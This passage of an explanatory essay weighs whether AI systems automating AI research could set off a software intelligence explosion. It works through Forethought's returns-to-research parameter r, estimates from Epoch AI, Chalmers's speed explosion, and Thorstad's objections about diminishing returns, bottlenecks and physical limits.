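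Fast progress might also leave out abilities that AGI needs. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, Lambert (2026) expects AI to become superhuman within a few years at the engineering needed to run large experiments. He thinks this will make research much easier without dramatically changing the nature of the models. In *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson asks whether intelligence consists of a few general abilities or a great many separate skills. If it consists of many skills, rapid gains in mathematics and coding may do little for most other jobs, which Hanson says AI has had little success in improving so far.

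These forecasters justify their dates with arguments about AI and computing, so a new finding about the history of economic growth would give them little reason to change those dates. A few months in which AI research sped up or stalled would matter much more.

### How AI could cause acceleration

I. J. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion does not depend on technological change having already accelerated. The philosopher David Thorstad quotes the original 1966 version in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. Good imagined a machine that could far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine "could design even better machines", and those could design better ones still. Good concluded that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

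The conclusion requires more than the ability to design a better machine. If each improvement is much smaller than the last, or takes much longer, progress fades, as it does in Yudkowsky's intelligence fizzle.

In his 2013 paper, Yudkowsky distinguished an intelligence explosion from a general economic or technological speed-up. The economy could grow much faster if companies could copy human-level AI workers as cheaply as other software, even if no copy ever became more intelligent. Past acceleration in economic growth is therefore not evidence that intelligence can improve itself.

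Chalmers distinguishes a speed explosion from an intelligence explosion. In a speed explosion, machines think faster without necessarily thinking better. Suppose computer designers take two years to double the speed of computers, and human-level AI systems take over the work. After two years they have doubled their own speed, so they do the next two years' worth of design in one year, the next in six months, then three months, and so on. These periods add up to four years, when speed would become infinite. In an intelligence explosion, each generation of machines is more intelligent than the last, whether or not it is faster. Either could happen without the other, though they would reinforce each other.

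The speed explosion argument extends a past trend in an unusual way, by assuming that each doubling of speed will keep requiring the same amount of design work rather than the same two calendar years. Muehlhauser and Salamon's distinction applies here too, because a trend that has been steady per year can accelerate if effort grows.

### When the feedback speeds up and when it fades

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines whether AI could set off such a process through better software alone. The process would start when AI systems can do all the research that improves AI software. Better software would then let the same chips run more or better AI researchers, but further improvements would also become harder to find.

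Forethought, a research organisation, illustrates this with a simple model in which one AI researcher writes one paper a month and the first two papers double the software's efficiency. The same chips can then run two AI researchers, and four after the next doubling. The table shows three generations under different assumptions about how quickly the work gets harder.

| Generation | AI researchers | Papers for next doubling, if the number triples | Months | Papers for next doubling, if the number rises by half | Months |
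|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |

Improvements get harder in both cases. In the first, the work required triples while the number of researchers only doubles, so progress slows. In the second, the number of researchers grows faster than the work required, so progress speeds up. If this speedup continued, efficiency would become infinite after eight months. If the work required exactly doubled each time, every doubling would take two months and growth would be exponential.

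Forethought expresses the condition with a number, r, which is how many times software doubles when the total amount of research ever done on it doubles. Progress speeds up if r is above 1 and fades if it is below 1. The general rule is:

time for next doubling = time for last doubling × 2^(1/r − 1)

The first case in the table corresponds to a long-run r of about 0.6, and the second to about 1.7. In the growth equation from earlier sections, A′ = g·S·A^φ, AI systems working as researchers make S grow in proportion to A. Growth is then faster than exponential whenever φ is above 0, whereas with a fixed number of researchers, φ would have to be above 1. This is Kremer's feedback loop with AI systems in place of people.

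Full automation would also cause a one-time jump in the pace of software progress. Forethought estimates that the efficiency of AI software has been doubling about every six months, and guesses that a huge AI workforce might shorten the doubling time to a month or two. The jump could be smaller at first. If an AI system needed thousands of seconds of thinking to match one second of an expert's work, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand experts.

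### Estimates of the returns to research

Before AI automates the work, researchers can estimate r by comparing past improvements in software with the growth of human research. The first five figures below come from Epoch AI, and Forethought worked out the last.

| Kind of software | Estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming, a method for planning and allocation | 1.1 |
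| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, measured by the data it needs | 1.6 |
| Programs that solve logical constraints | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | About 4 |

Five of the six estimates are above 1, but none is precise. The range for image recognition is 0.8 to 2.4, and that doesn't account for the possibility that the number of researchers is a poor measure of research effort. That estimate is also for the efficiency of training a system, but the number of AI researchers in the model depends on the efficiency of running one. For algorithms in general, Forethought divided a typical improvement of 28% a year by growth of roughly 7% a year in programming jobs and computer science degrees, which is a very rough measure of research.

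Forethought's best guess is that r is about 1 to 4 for AI software. This is higher than most of the estimates because it includes improvements they leave out, such as new abilities and better ways of using a finished model.

The biggest uncertainty is the role of computing power. Past researchers had more of it every year, so some of the progress that appears to come from their work may have come from larger experiments. They could also look for easy improvements at each new scale, which would be impossible if the number of chips stayed fixed. Forethought therefore lowers its guess to about 0.5 to 2 for research with a fixed number of chips.

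The ends of that range differ enormously. The next table applies the rule above to a thousandfold improvement, or about ten doublings, assuming the first doubling takes one month.

| Value of r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for a thousandfold improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 200% | 85 years |
| 0.7 | 135% | 4.5 years |
| 1 | 100% | 10 months |
| 2 | 71% | 3.3 months |
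| 3 | 63% | 2.7 months |

Existing evidence doesn't narrow r enough to show which of these outcomes to expect. Progress could be rapid even without an explosion. In the table, an r of 0.7 would still bring roughly a 30-fold improvement in the first year.

In a more recent analysis, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, according to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*. This makes an intelligence explosion less likely but doesn't rule one out, because research capacity could grow faster than ideas get harder to find.

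Experiments and training could also slow the process. Forethought replies that each experiment would need less computing power as software became more efficient. AI researchers could also learn from small experiments, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. If training a new model takes months, developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten the next training run. For example, a 30-fold gain could cut a run to a third of its length and leave a tenfold gain for improving the model.

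These replies describe ways around the obstacles but don't show that they would work well enough. Some of the most important improvements might appear only in large experiments, and a company that uses part of each gain to train models faster has less left for making them better. But r can be above 1 even with some such losses, so the obstacles alone don't rule out an explosion.

### Thorstad's objections

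Thorstad thinks AI is unlikely to become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people through rapid self-improvement. He regards the claim that it will as extraordinary, and so as requiring extraordinary evidence. Even if intelligence doubled every two years, a thousandfold increase would take 20 years, so most accounts of an intelligence explosion assume faster growth.

Thorstad finds the evidence offered so far too weak to show that more intelligent designers build proportionately more intelligent machines. Chalmers supports the idea by comparing the computing pioneer Alan Turing with an average person. He argues that the difference between them was small, but Turing's designs led to the computer. Thorstad answers that one case from the early days of computing, when the easiest discoveries were still available, can't show that the pattern would last through many generations of machines.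 He also notes that some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing machines.

Thorstad's main objection is that ideas get harder to find. In the United States, the number of new drugs approved per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research fell from more than 40 in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish are caught first. A better angler would still find fewer easy fish left, so putting AI systems in charge of research wouldn't remove the problem.

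That is probably true, but the effect depends on how quickly the problem grows. By Bloom and colleagues' figures, each doubling of transistor density on chips required about 14% more research than the last. If each doubling of density also doubled the speed of AI designers, the next doubling would take 57% as long. In Chalmers's speed explosion, the time to reach infinite speed would rise from 4 years to about 4.7. This calculation leaves out factories and physical limits, and density no longer translates so directly into speed. Still, diminishing returns as large as those in the history of chips would not be enough to prevent an explosion, though those in drug research might be.

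Bottlenecks are harder to dismiss. Thorstad points out that if nine-tenths of a process can become faster and the rest can't, the whole process can become at most ten times as fast. A new chip factory takes a long time to build however quickly its designers think. Forethought's software-only model doesn't depend on new factories, but it does depend on experiments. AI researchers might find methods that need less of the slow step, but nobody can know in advance whether they will. Even with a permanent bottleneck of this size, research could go almost ten times as fast as before, making nearly a decade of progress in a year.

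Physical limits would eventually end any explosion. Thorstad notes that the smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom and that chips can overheat. Forethought accepts that software running on a fixed set of chips must also have a limit, but sees no reason to think the limit lies just above human ability. People may be the first animals on Earth intelligent enough to do science. This makes it plausible that ability could rise far above human level, but it doesn't show how far AI could get quickly.

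Thorstad's last objection is that intelligence grows more slowly than the computing power behind it. Transistor counts rose about 33 million times between 1972 and 2022, and few people would say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent. He cites research in which exponential growth in computing power brought at most linear gains in chess, Go, weather prediction and other tasks. This is a strong argument against inferring an intelligence explosion from Moore's law. But the result depends partly on the scale used to measure performance. In the Elo ratings used for chess, every extra 400 points multiplies the expected odds of winning by ten, so a linear rise in rating means an exponential rise in the odds. Forethought measures AI by how much research it can do, which is more relevant to the feedback loop but very hard to estimate.

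None of these objections shows that AGI is unreachable. Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that AI may come close to human intelligence, but he doubts that explosive growth would follow.

His objections can still affect estimates of when AGI will arrive, because AI might automate AI research before it can do everything else that people do. Patel and Kokotajlo expect the resulting speed-up in research to lead to AGI. If bottlenecks or diminishing returns keep the speed-up small, their dates are probably too early, and Erdil's median of 2040 becomes more plausible.
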